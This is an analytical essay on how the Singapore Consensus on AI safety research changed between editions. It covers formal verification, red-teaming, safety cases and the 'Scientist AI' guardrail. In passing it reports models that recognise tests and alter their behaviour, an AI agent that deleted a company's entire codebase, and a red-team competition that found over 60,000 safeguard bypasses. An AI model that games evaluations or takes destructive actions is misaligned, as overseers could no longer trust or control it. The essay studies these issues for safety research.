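| Understanding behaviour and cognition (2.3.3) | Developers have used interpretability to supplement some evaluations of alignment | Unique ways to find and address deception and other harmful behaviour | Unclear how much unique practical value it has, and studies of "model psychology" are unlikely to give very strong assurances |

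Red-teaming has the best record. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition, reported by Zou and colleagues in 2025, in which attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Developers can use such results immediately to fix their systems, but nobody can infer from the attacks found how many remain. In the chapter on risk assessment, Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. More testing can raise this bound but can't establish an upper bound. They add that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risks.

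A formal guarantee is meant to supply that upper limit. The boxes on red-teaming and quantitative verification therefore describe methods with different purposes. Red-teaming finds failures and works now, whereas quantitative verification would rule failures out but doesn't yet work on frontier models. A developer choosing between them this year should choose red-teaming. That doesn't imply that enough red-teaming would eventually make guarantees unnecessary, and the 2026 edition doesn't claim that it would. The edition also doesn't mention the connection between the two methods, and its passage on worst-case risks doesn't refer to 2.3.2.

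Interpretability comes between the two. Developers have used it in evaluations and have begun using it to monitor the internals of running models. But Bengio and colleagues write that it may not beat simpler techniques, which is hard to reconcile with the "unique" advantages described in the same box. As in the International AI Safety Report, interpretability appears to be closer to practical use than formal methods but is no more able to provide strong assurance.

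The box on quantitative verification is the weakest and least informative of the three. Its entry for recent developments doesn't describe any. The subsection cites only two works, the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Michaud and colleagues on turning learned algorithms into code, and both were already in the first edition. The subsections on red-teaming and interpretability cite several papers from 2026. If a search for recent results on guarantees found none, it would have been useful to state that, because readers can't tell whether there was no progress or whether nobody looked for it.

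The phrase "common or practical" joins two different claims. A method can be uncommon because nobody has funded it or because it doesn't work, and only the second reason could justify spending less on research into it. According to the subsection's main text, strong assurance about frontier behaviour is "not possible" at present. That claim is stronger than "not practical", but narrower. It concerns assurance about everything the model does, so it doesn't rule out a useful proof about one part of a system, such as the payment program or the sandbox.

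### The note for policymakers

Another addition in 2026 is a four-page note called "Research Priorities by Policy Area", meant to inform research funding, standards and international coordination. It lists the research directions that experts consider most urgent in seven areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control. The note gives the relevant section numbers after each item, so readers can check which parts of the main text it covers.

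The note refers to 16 of the 21 numbered topics, but not to subsection 2.3.2, on quantitative verification. It doesn't mention proofs of safety or bounds on the probability of failure under any other number either. The executive summary and the list of new research priorities that opens the chapter on development also leave them out. An official who reads only these parts would not learn that research on formal guarantees exists.

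One idea from the report's text on guarantees does appear in the note. Under loss of control, Bengio and colleagues recommend "using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents" and refer to section 3.2, where the "Scientist AI" appears. But they leave out the error bounds, which would distinguish this guardrail from an ordinary filter. The note also recommends hardware that lets companies or states "prove" that they are keeping their commitments. Here, "prove" means to provide trustworthy evidence about which programs ran on which chips. Such evidence could show that a developer had kept to an agreed limit on training, but not that the resulting model was safe.

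The note recommends sandboxing AI agents so that mistakes stay contained, and a reference to subsection 2.3.2 would have been natural at least there. That subsection names proofs about containment measures as one use of formal verification, and anyone relying on a sandbox has good reason to want a proof that nothing gets out of it. Neither the note nor the new subsection on agents makes this link, although the latter points out that an agent's safety depends on its prompts, tools and environment as well as on the model.

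The note is a selection from a selection, so the topics it omits, including formal methods, were presumably considered less urgent. But four other topics also lack a reference: truthfulness and honesty, trustworthy interaction between agents, the study of models' behaviour and cognition, and institutions for AI agents. It would be strange to conclude that honesty in AI systems was considered unimportant, or that there was no interest in how agents interact, when the edition is largely about agents.

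One of the references is also wrong, which makes them less reliable as evidence. The note sends readers to section 4.1 for ways to identify and authenticate agents, but that material is in section 4.3. In the 2025 edition, agent authentication was part of the section on monitoring the AI ecosystem, which became 4.1. The note may follow an older outline, so a missing number may be an oversight. The missing subject is harder to explain this way, because the executive summary omits it too.

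### Why the passages shrank

Neither edition explains the cut, so the reasons have to be inferred from the pattern of changes. Part of it looks like ordinary tidying. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that methods for quantitative safety and formal verification "also include safe-by-design approaches", which comes close to admitting that 2.2.6 and 2.3.2 overlapped. Merging them saved space and avoided repetition. Many other topics also lost space. The second edition has no separate subsection on metrology, the science of measurement. The 2025 subsection had included a call for research on quantitative risk assessment. The second edition also dropped the subsection on model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to test whether safety methods can find it. Researchers had already run such experiments successfully, so a topic could lose its subsection even when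 it was ready for use.

But saving space can't fully explain the changes. The main text grew by 13 pages, so there was room for guarantees, but it was used for other things. Brevity doesn't explain the changes of wording either, since "have specific safety-related properties" is longer than "meet precise specifications".

The shift towards agents and incidents explains more. Bengio and colleagues state in the executive summary that they updated the text because of growing misuse, more capable models that anyone can download, AI behaviour that undermines oversight, and the spread of autonomous agents. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also mentions misuse, incidents and agents when it describes the new edition on its page for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. The subsection on agents now has the number that guaranteed safety by design used to have, which fits this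 explanation.

The time scale fits too, since Bengio and colleagues expect AI to disrupt cybersecurity within months and think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. They also think that established methods such as red-teaming and monitoring could probably have prevented some recent incidents. In July 2025, for example, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Denying it permission to delete files would have prevented this without a formal proof. If the urgent problem is that companies don't use the methods they already have, research on world models will not be a top priority.

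A comparison within the chapter supports this explanation over one based on readiness alone. The new edition has a subsection on trustworthy interaction between agents, 2.2.7, that was not in the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues write there that the relevant techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems". They find much the same defect in formal methods, which lost their subsection. The obvious difference between the two fields is that the one added is about agents.

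Still, the events of the year could have been a reason to say more about guarantees. The 2026 edition reports that some models can now tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that for this reason its tests of a Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues had used this problem, among others, to argue that testing is not enough. The 2026 edition proposes better tests and monitoring, which are sensible in the short run, but it doesn't discuss whether the problem makes guarantees more valuable. The stated reasons for the update therefore explain why new topics were added, but they don't fully explain why the discussion of guarantees had to shrink.

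The remaining explanation is lower confidence, and there is some evidence for it. The "strong potential foundation" of 2025 became assurances "for some AI systems", and "guaranteed safety by design" became systems that are "in some ways" safe by design, with "safe by design" itself in quotation marks. Together with the move from safety to safety-related properties, these edits suggest lower expectations of guarantees than before, or at least a wish to promise less.

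The 2026 text is also more cautious about other methods, so its change in tone is weak evidence about any single method. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that interpretability techniques "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition", whereas the 2026 text questions whether new techniques are broadly useful. The 2025 text calls attempts to quantify how well several layers of oversight work together "promising", but the 2026 text calls them only "another approach". The writing team also changed, and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the position paper on guaranteed safe AI, was a writing coordinator only for the first edition.

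The best-supported explanation is the turn to agents and incidents, combined with the merging of two overlapping subsections. Lower ambition for guarantees is also plausible. The document does not support the explanation that confidence fell because the research had failed, since it cites no failed attempt, no new objection and no result on guarantees later than 2024.

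## The design methods named: program synthesis, world models and verified components

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus named three ways to design a system whose properties can be proved: turning what a neural network has learned into verified code, modelling the system's effects on the world, and assembling the system from verified parts. All three have worked on narrow tasks where people can define a correct result exactly, but they are harder to apply when the task depends on human behaviour or on everyday concepts that nobody can define that precisely. Assembly from verified parts has the strongest record, because engineers have used machine-checked proofs to build a complete operating-system kernel.

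### Turning a network into readable code

A neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers that people usually can't interpret. Verifiable program synthesis would replace the network, or part of it, with an ordinary program that does the same job. People could then read the program and verify it with existing proof methods for software.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the first half of this plan with a method called MIPS. The input is a set of examples, such as pairs of binary numbers and their sums, and the output is a program in the language Python. To get from one to the other, MIPS trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory. At step *i* the network computes

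h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the new item, h_i the hidden state and y_i the output, and *f* and *g* are themselves small neural networks.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that makes no errors on the test data. Even in a small network the weights look random, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. MIPS therefore rewrites them in a simpler standard form, then looks for a pattern in the hidden states. In the network that had learned binary addition, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the digit to write down and the carry.

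When hidden states represent whole numbers, the gaps between them are multiples of a common step. Suppose the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the states equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS can work with those four whole numbers instead. Once every state has a label of this kind, *f* and *g* become tables that list an output for each input. The last step is to find a short formula that fits each table. For addition, MIPS found the column method taught in school, in base two. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the carry and the two digits being added) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

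Such a program is short enough to prove correct. Let A_i and B_i be the numbers formed by the last *i* digits of the two inputs, S_i the number formed by the digits written so far, and b_i the carry. The invariant is

S_i + 2^i × b_i = A_i + B_i.

The invariant holds at the start, when everything is zero. Each step preserves it, because the two rules ensure that the three bits add up to the new digit plus twice the new carry. The program therefore adds numbers of any length correctly, including lengths not seen in training. Michaud and colleagues proved the same result with Dafny, a verification tool. The program was generated automatically, but they did the verification by hand.

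Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, such as summing the last five numbers in a list or predicting the path of a falling object. MIPS solved 32, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn, and GPT-4 Turbo was given only a pair of ten-item lists for each task, though it had three attempts. They write that their benchmark can never show MIPS to be better than a language model. The comparison does show that MIPS can find programs without being given any human code, and that in early 2024 this sometimes worked where a language model failed.

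MIPS failed in two main ways. Sometimes the hidden states were noisy, so a few entries in the table came out wrong and no formula fitted. A person could often guess the right formula anyway, but the software could not. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stored information as continuous values, so there were no clusters to label. Both problems are likely to be worse in larger networks. No network in the experiment needed more than 81 numbers in its hidden state. Michaud and colleagues left larger networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, to future work.

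Size is not the only difficulty, because some skills are hard to write down or define exactly. Song and colleagues compare a network to a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. Even if somebody extracted that second algorithm as a program, there would be no exact definition of "looks like my mother" to verify it against. A system built this way would keep only the skills that people can turn into verified code, so Song and colleagues also describe the method as a way of reducing capabilities. That loss may be acceptable in a rocket, but a chatbot would lose most of what people use it for.

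### Models that leave nothing out

A verified program can still do harm if its designers misunderstand how its outputs affect the world. A world model is meant to describe those effects, and it needs to represent causes, not just patterns. In the tank's records, the pump is usually off when the tank is nearly full. A purely statistical model could learn this pattern, but switching off the pump doesn't fill the tank. A *probabilistic causal model* lists the relevant quantities, states which of them directly affect which others, and gives probabilities for the effects. For the tank, the level affects the sensor reading, the reading affects the pump, and the pump affects the next level. The model can then predict what will happen if a person or an AI system sets the pump directly.

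A detailed causal model may be too large for a verifier to handle, so researchers simplify it. A simplified model is a *sound abstraction* if it includes everything that could really happen. For example, a model of the original tank controller with an accurate sensor can replace the exact level with three bands: low (under 97 litres), high (from 97 to just under 99) and danger (99 or more). The verifier then needs only two checks, instead of an argument about infinitely many levels. From the low band, the pump adds at most 2 litres, so the next band is low or high. From the high band, the pump stays off and the band doesn't change. Because the tank starts low, it never reaches the danger band.

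In symbols, let α(x) be the band that contains level *x*, N(x) the set of levels that could follow *x*, and M(b) the set of bands that the simplified model allows after band *b*. The abstraction is sound if, for every level *x*,

{α(y) : y ∈ N(x)} ⊆ M(α(x)).

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version that also handles probabilities. If somebody had built the bands from records of a weak pump and left out the step from low to high, the inclusion would fail, and so might any proof that relied on it. A sound model can instead be too coarse. With only two bands, "under 98" and "98 or more", the upper band would contain both safe and overflowing levels, so the model could never rule out a spill. A sound model that is too coarse causes false alarms but doesn't give false reassurance.

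Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control much of the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need machine learning for anything as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read, or a learning algorithm could infer many candidate models from data and weight them by how well they fit. Many learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, and keeping many candidates is one way to represent the uncertainty. Inferring and weighting the candidates exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers have to approximate.

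The most ambitious proposal is to prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. This would require an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

### The levels, and ARIA's targets

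Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of a guaranteed safe AI system by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales have different lengths, and the same number on two scales doesn't mean equal strength.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
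| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
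| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, also guided by internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
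| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A high level therefore doesn't mean that a method is ready. Level 5 for world models has no model, which suits claims that don't depend on the surroundings, such as a claim that a filter never lets through ten particular digits. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

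These levels became targets in a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI system within an agreed specification. The programme aimed for levels 2 to 4 for world models. For the verifier, it aimed for level 6 in reasoning about the model and levels 7 to 9 in safety guarantees. Dalrymple had widened this last range after the first version of the plan to include estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing time. In the position paper, strong guarantees begin just above level 7.

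Dalrymple's example of a specification was a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This is an exact version of "do no harm", provided the model can predict what would have happened otherwise.

Dalrymple chose the programme's applications cautiously, looking for problems that were already understood in principle, could be measured well, and were not too sensitive to their starting conditions. Running an electricity grid is a good example, because the difficulty comes mostly from the number of components. This was a sensible choice for a first demonstration, but success on a grid would have revealed little about modelling the millions of people who talk to a chatbot.

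The planned test of the machine-learning methods did not go ahead. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting a team for the main phase of that work. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed would probably soon arrive anyway. The programme's new director set out a revised plan in May 2026. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, £18 million meant for machine learning went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The programme cannot yet show whether the original levels are within reach, and its first practical results are likely to concern software, which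 is much easier to specify than the world at large.

### Does the model fit the world?

No proof can establish that a world model is accurate, because a proof takes the model as its starting point. Someone has to compare the model with observations, and that comparison limits how strong the guarantee can be. Suppose the tank's owner checks the model's predictions against 10,000 real steps and finds no errors. If the steps are independent, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3 in 10,000 per step. The position paper's formula, (1 − ε)^*n*, then gives a guarantee of only about 5 per cent for the next 10,000 steps. To reach 99 per cent, the owner would need about 3 million steps without an error, under unchanged conditions.

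The proof can still be useful, because the evidence for a model doesn't all have to come from the system it describes. If it did, the owner could simply have watched for spills during those 3 million steps. The pump's maximum flow may be well known from the physics of pumps and from tests of thousands of identical ones. A model made of separate, readable claims can draw on all that evidence. The main evidence for a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is its own record of predictions, which is a good reason to rank it lowest among the actual models in the table. For the same reason, I expect guarantees to remain weakest where there is the least outside evidence, such as in predicting how people will respond to a new AI system.

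Monitoring can catch some errors after release. In Dalrymple's programme, a typical certificate states that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a given range. While the system runs, a monitor can check whether A holds. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period leaves less for the verifier to prove. But a monitor can respond to a problem only if it detects it early enough. If a drug causes harm ten years after a patient takes it, that harm may be the first sign that the model was wrong.

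### Building from verified parts

Compositional verification divides a large proof into smaller ones, each about a single component. The components fit together when the condition that one proof establishes is the condition that the next one assumes. Computer scientists write {P} A {Q} for the claim that if P holds before component A runs, Q holds afterwards. The basic rule is then

{P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together give {P} A; B {R}.

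Suppose the tank has three sensors, and component A reports the middle of their three readings. Its assumption P is that at least two sensors are accurate to within 1 litre, and Q is that the middle reading is within 1 litre of the true level. If P holds, Q must also hold, even if the third sensor is wildly wrong.

Component B is the controller, which assumes Q and runs the pump only when the reported level is below 97 litres. The true level is then below 98 litres, and the pump adds at most 2, so the tank stays below 100, which is R. The proof about B does not depend on the number of sensors. An engineer could replace A with a camera and would only have to prove that the new component also establishes Q.

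The chain depends on P, and limescale could spoil all three sensors at once. The components can also interfere with each other through the tank. If the running pump splashes water onto two of the sensors, B makes A's assumption false, even though each proof is correct by itself. Someone has to check that no component makes another's assumptions false.

AI adds another difficulty because many learned components have no exact specification. For example, nobody can fully define a correct answer for the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two ways around this. Engineers can specify safety for the whole car, for instance that it avoids collisions, and use software to work out what each part must contribute. They can also choose components, and simplified versions of them, that are easier to analyse. A third option, often the best for a language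 model, is to assume nothing about its output and design the next component to handle any input.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known large example of such a proof is for an operating system's kernel and involves no AI. The kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the code of a small kernel, also named seL4, always follows its specification. That kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code.

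Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The most abstract description states what each request to the kernel should do, the second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. They proved that each more detailed description does only what the one above it allows. The real tank relates to its three bands in much the same way.

Within this framework, the proof is divided along the boundaries between functions, the small units that make up a program. Each function has conditions that must hold before it runs and others that must hold afterwards. About 80 per cent of the properties concern invariants. These take a lot of work to prove because every part of the kernel has to preserve them, even parts that seem unrelated to them.

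Interruptions can also break the chain. If the processor switches to another activity after A prepares the conditions for B, that activity may undo A's work before B runs. The designers therefore ran the kernel with interrupts mostly disabled and limited the proof to machines with a single processor. They designed the kernel so that they could verify it, rather than trying to verify a finished system.

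Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, estimates that the work took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and new tools. The proof was 200,000 lines long and covered 7,500 lines of C, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The group therefore verified about 300 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 3,000 person-years. However, much of the original work went into tools that others can reuse, and AI systems that write proofs could reduce the effort further.

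The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and compiler were correct. The seL4 project later extended the proof to the processor instructions that the compiler produces from the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. People still check the assembly code, start-up code and cache management by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. They describe a proposal to prevent this by starting from simple hardware parts, such as sensors and memory devices, each with a proof that it meets its specification.

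According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and nobody has found a violation of a proved property since 2009. Although this is the project's own claim and covers only proved properties, it is good evidence that a proof about real software can hold for years. The project accepts no change to the code until the proofs pass again. A similar rule would be hard to apply to a language model, because retraining can change billions of numbers at once.

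Other proofs can also build on the kernel's proof. The kernel guarantees only that the mechanism for allocating memory works, and leaves decisions about how to allocate it to a separate program. Developers can verify that program separately, relying on what Klein and colleagues proved about the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe methods for building larger verified systems this way. But the kernel's proof doesn't show that the memory program makes sensible decisions, and Trustworthy Systems warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture.

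### Guarantees for some modules only

Song and colleagues suggested that a guarantee might cover only some modules of an AI system, and the record of these methods supports this. Dalrymple and colleagues give several examples that need neither a complete world model nor a definition of harm. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would hold whoever sent the order, even if an AI system had designed the sequence and tried to disguise its purpose.

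Such a proof would leave many risks uncovered. The synthesiser might still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or two harmless-looking fragments that someone could join later. An AI system could send its order to another company whose machine has no such check. It could also do harm that doesn't involve DNA, such as helping someone break into a hospital's computers. For these other routes, developers would need proofs about other modules or would have to rely on testing and monitoring.

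## Numerical risk limits: aviation, safety cases and the "Scientist AI" guardrail

The maker of a jet engine must show that dangerous failures will occur at most about once in ten million flight hours. Engineers support this figure with calculations, tests, past experience and judgement, and they do not have to prove it mathematically. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus nevertheless compares mathematical bounds on AI risk to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and Bengio and colleagues kept the comparison in the 2026 edition. Neither edition gives figures. The comparison is reasonable as a goal, because regulators could make good use of a justified limit on an AI system's risk, but it is misleading if readers conclude that the older industries already have formal guarantees.

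### The targets and how companies meet them

| System | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | A system failure that would destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each kind of failure |
| Jet engine | A dangerous failure, such as debris bursting through the casing | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per engine flight hour |
| US nuclear reactor | Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
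| US nuclear reactor | A large, early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |

Aviation regulators derived the figure for airliners from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that about 100 different system failures could each destroy an aircraft, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. Nobody could repeat this calculation for general-purpose AI, which has no comparable accident record and no agreed list of ways to fail.

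The US rule for jet engines states that absolute proof is not possible at such low probabilities, and it lets makers rely on engineering judgement and previous experience, together with sound design and testing. For some parts, such as the heavy discs that hold the blades, makers don't have to estimate a probability and instead follow detailed requirements on materials, manufacture and replacement. Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure probability for software either, because they know of no sound way to estimate how many bugs remain. They ask for a strict development process, with more checks where a bug could bring down the aircraft. This considerably weakens the comparison between aviation and AI, since a language model has more in common with software than with a turbine blade.

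Nuclear operators calculate their figures by tracing sequences of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then all fail one time in 1,000, and the staff are too slow to restore power one time in ten. This sequence damages the core with a probability of 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 200,000 per year. The operator adds up all the sequences its engineers can think of, so the total leaves out any they missed. The estimated probabilities of the known sequences can also be wrong. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although many of the world's reactors never had to meet the US target.

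### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. It passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a machine fails at most once in a billion hours on average, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The test would take about 340,000 years with one machine, or 340 years with a thousand. The CFM56, one of the most widely used jet engine families, needed more than three decades of airline service to reach one billion hours. A single failure during the test would raise the required time to about 4.7 billion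 hours.

Engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and multiplying the results. A fleet of aircraft can supply 300,000 failure-free hours for a hydraulic system, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 per hour. If a second system is just as reliable and fails independently, both fail in the same hour at most once in ten billion hours. But if only 1 per cent of failures disable both systems, that figure becomes once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse. In 1989 a disc in the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa. The debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died.

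AI companies can accumulate trials faster than engine makers, because a popular chatbot may answer three billion prompts within weeks. But somebody still has to recognise the failures. If an automatic checker catches only half of the harmful replies, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the trials set no limit on how often that harm occurs.

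The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 3,000 test prompts come from 100 people, and a model that fails on one of a person's prompts fails on all of them. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the upper limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Attackers cause a much bigger problem because they choose the prompts that work. A model may fail on only one random prompt in a billion, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it a thousand times and post it online.

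Similarly, when a developer updates the model or gives it a new tool, the old trials no longer count unless someone can argue that the change doesn't matter. A developer who wants a limit in aviation's range therefore needs to understand why the system is safe, not just how often it has been safe.

### What a safety case adds

Engineers in several industries put this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers. Formal proofs are most useful for arguments about control, because many control measures are ordinary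 programs. It is less clear whether anyone could prove that a model itself behaves well.

Take again the AI agent whose payment program provably never pays out more than £100 a day. The company that uses it claims that the chance of losing more than £100 on any given day is below 1 in 1,000. Its safety case might cover three ways to lose the money:

| How the agent could lose the money | Evidence | Probability per day |
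|---|---|---|
| Through the payment program | A proof, plus a judgement that the computer runs the code as written | 0.00001 |
| By stealing a bank password | 6,000 simulated days of attacks without a success, so 3/6,000 | 0.0005 |
| By persuading an employee to pay | Expert judgement | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.00091 |

The total is just inside the limit. The proof has reduced the first risk to about 1 per cent of the total, so the company can concentrate on the other two. But a formal guarantee for one part of a safety case can't make up for a weak estimate in another. If the risk from employees were twice the experts' estimate, the total would be 0.00131 and the claim would fail. The total also isn't a mathematical bound, because it combines a proof, a statistical limit and two opinions.

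In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was already feasible to write rudimentary safety cases for frontier AI. They expected that safety cases for future systems would probably need significant research breakthroughs, because the systems' inner workings are opaque and people use them for almost anything. Proofs about the surrounding software help a little with the opacity, since they can hold regardless of what the model does. They help much less with open-ended use, because a safety case has to list what could go wrong.

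Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have drafted a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and sketched an argument about control. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that people often consider monitoring an essential component of a safety case. A company can write a safety case from tests and monitoring alone, without any numerical limit, so promising a safety case is a much weaker commitment than an aviation target.

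### The "Scientist AI" guardrail

The "Scientist AI" guardrail in the Consensus would numerically estimate the risk of each action an AI agent takes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe the system behind it, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. They identify intelligence, the ability to act, and goals as the three components of agency. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. It would learn from human writing, but treat each sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and assess separately whether the sentence is true.

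Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old files, and a safety rule forbids harming customers. The Scientist AI first considers what the rule could plausibly mean, for instance whether losing a customer's old invoices counts as harm. It then estimates the probability that the deletion would violate at least one plausible reading of the rule. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. It might then hand the task to a simpler system with narrower abilities.

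In the same proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models in the short term to estimate risks and give brief explanations. In the long term, they suggest training a new system from scratch to avoid copying human goals from human text. The long-term plan could provide much stronger guarantees but requires much more new research.

### The theorem

The mathematical support comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). It considers a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could overrule the correct one, but the highest forecast of harm from any of them is always at least as high as the correct theory's forecast. The guardrail uses this highest forecast, and considers only theories that remain plausible given the data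 so that a far-fetched one can't determine the result.

To state this exactly, let P(*i*) be the probability of theory *i* before any data, and P_t(*i*) its probability after *t* observations, updated by Bayes' rule. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Theory *i* belongs to the plausible set K_t if P_t(*i*) is at least α times the combined probability of *i* and every theory ranked above it. Let *i\** be the true theory. If α < δ × P(*i\**), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time *t* and in every situation *x*,

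P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ the largest value of P(harm | x, theory i) for any i in K_t.

The proof starts from the fact that data generated by the true theory do not, on average, increase 1/P_t(*i\**). A standard inequality then shows that the probability of P_t(*i\**) ever falling below δ × P(*i\**) is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's probability stays above α, so the theory always belongs to the plausible set. The highest risk in that set is therefore at least the true risk.

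The theorem assumes that the theories can be listed, that the true one is on the list with a starting probability above zero, and that someone can calculate the updated probabilities exactly. Harm has to be an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory must give it a probability. The observations do not have to be independent. The paper also has a simpler version for independent observations from a fixed distribution. This version uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. It holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't state how much.

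The main theorem has a great advantage over counting successful trials, because its limit holds in every situation. An attacker gains nothing by choosing an unusual one, provided the guardrail calculates the probabilities exactly.

### Two theories and one folder

Suppose the data leave two theories about the folder. According to the first, which has a probability of 0.9, the files are copies, and deleting them does harm with probability 0.001. According to the second, which has a probability of 0.1, some of the files are the only copies, and the probability of harm is 0.2. The average risk is

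0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209.

The worst plausible risk is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion, and one that uses the worst plausible risk blocks it.

If the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are right, about 2 per cent of such deletions will do harm, and the weighted average is the sensible rule for files that are easy to replace. The cautious rule is better when a mistake would be irreversible or when nobody has much confidence in the weights. It is often best to look at the files first, because more data may show which theory is true.

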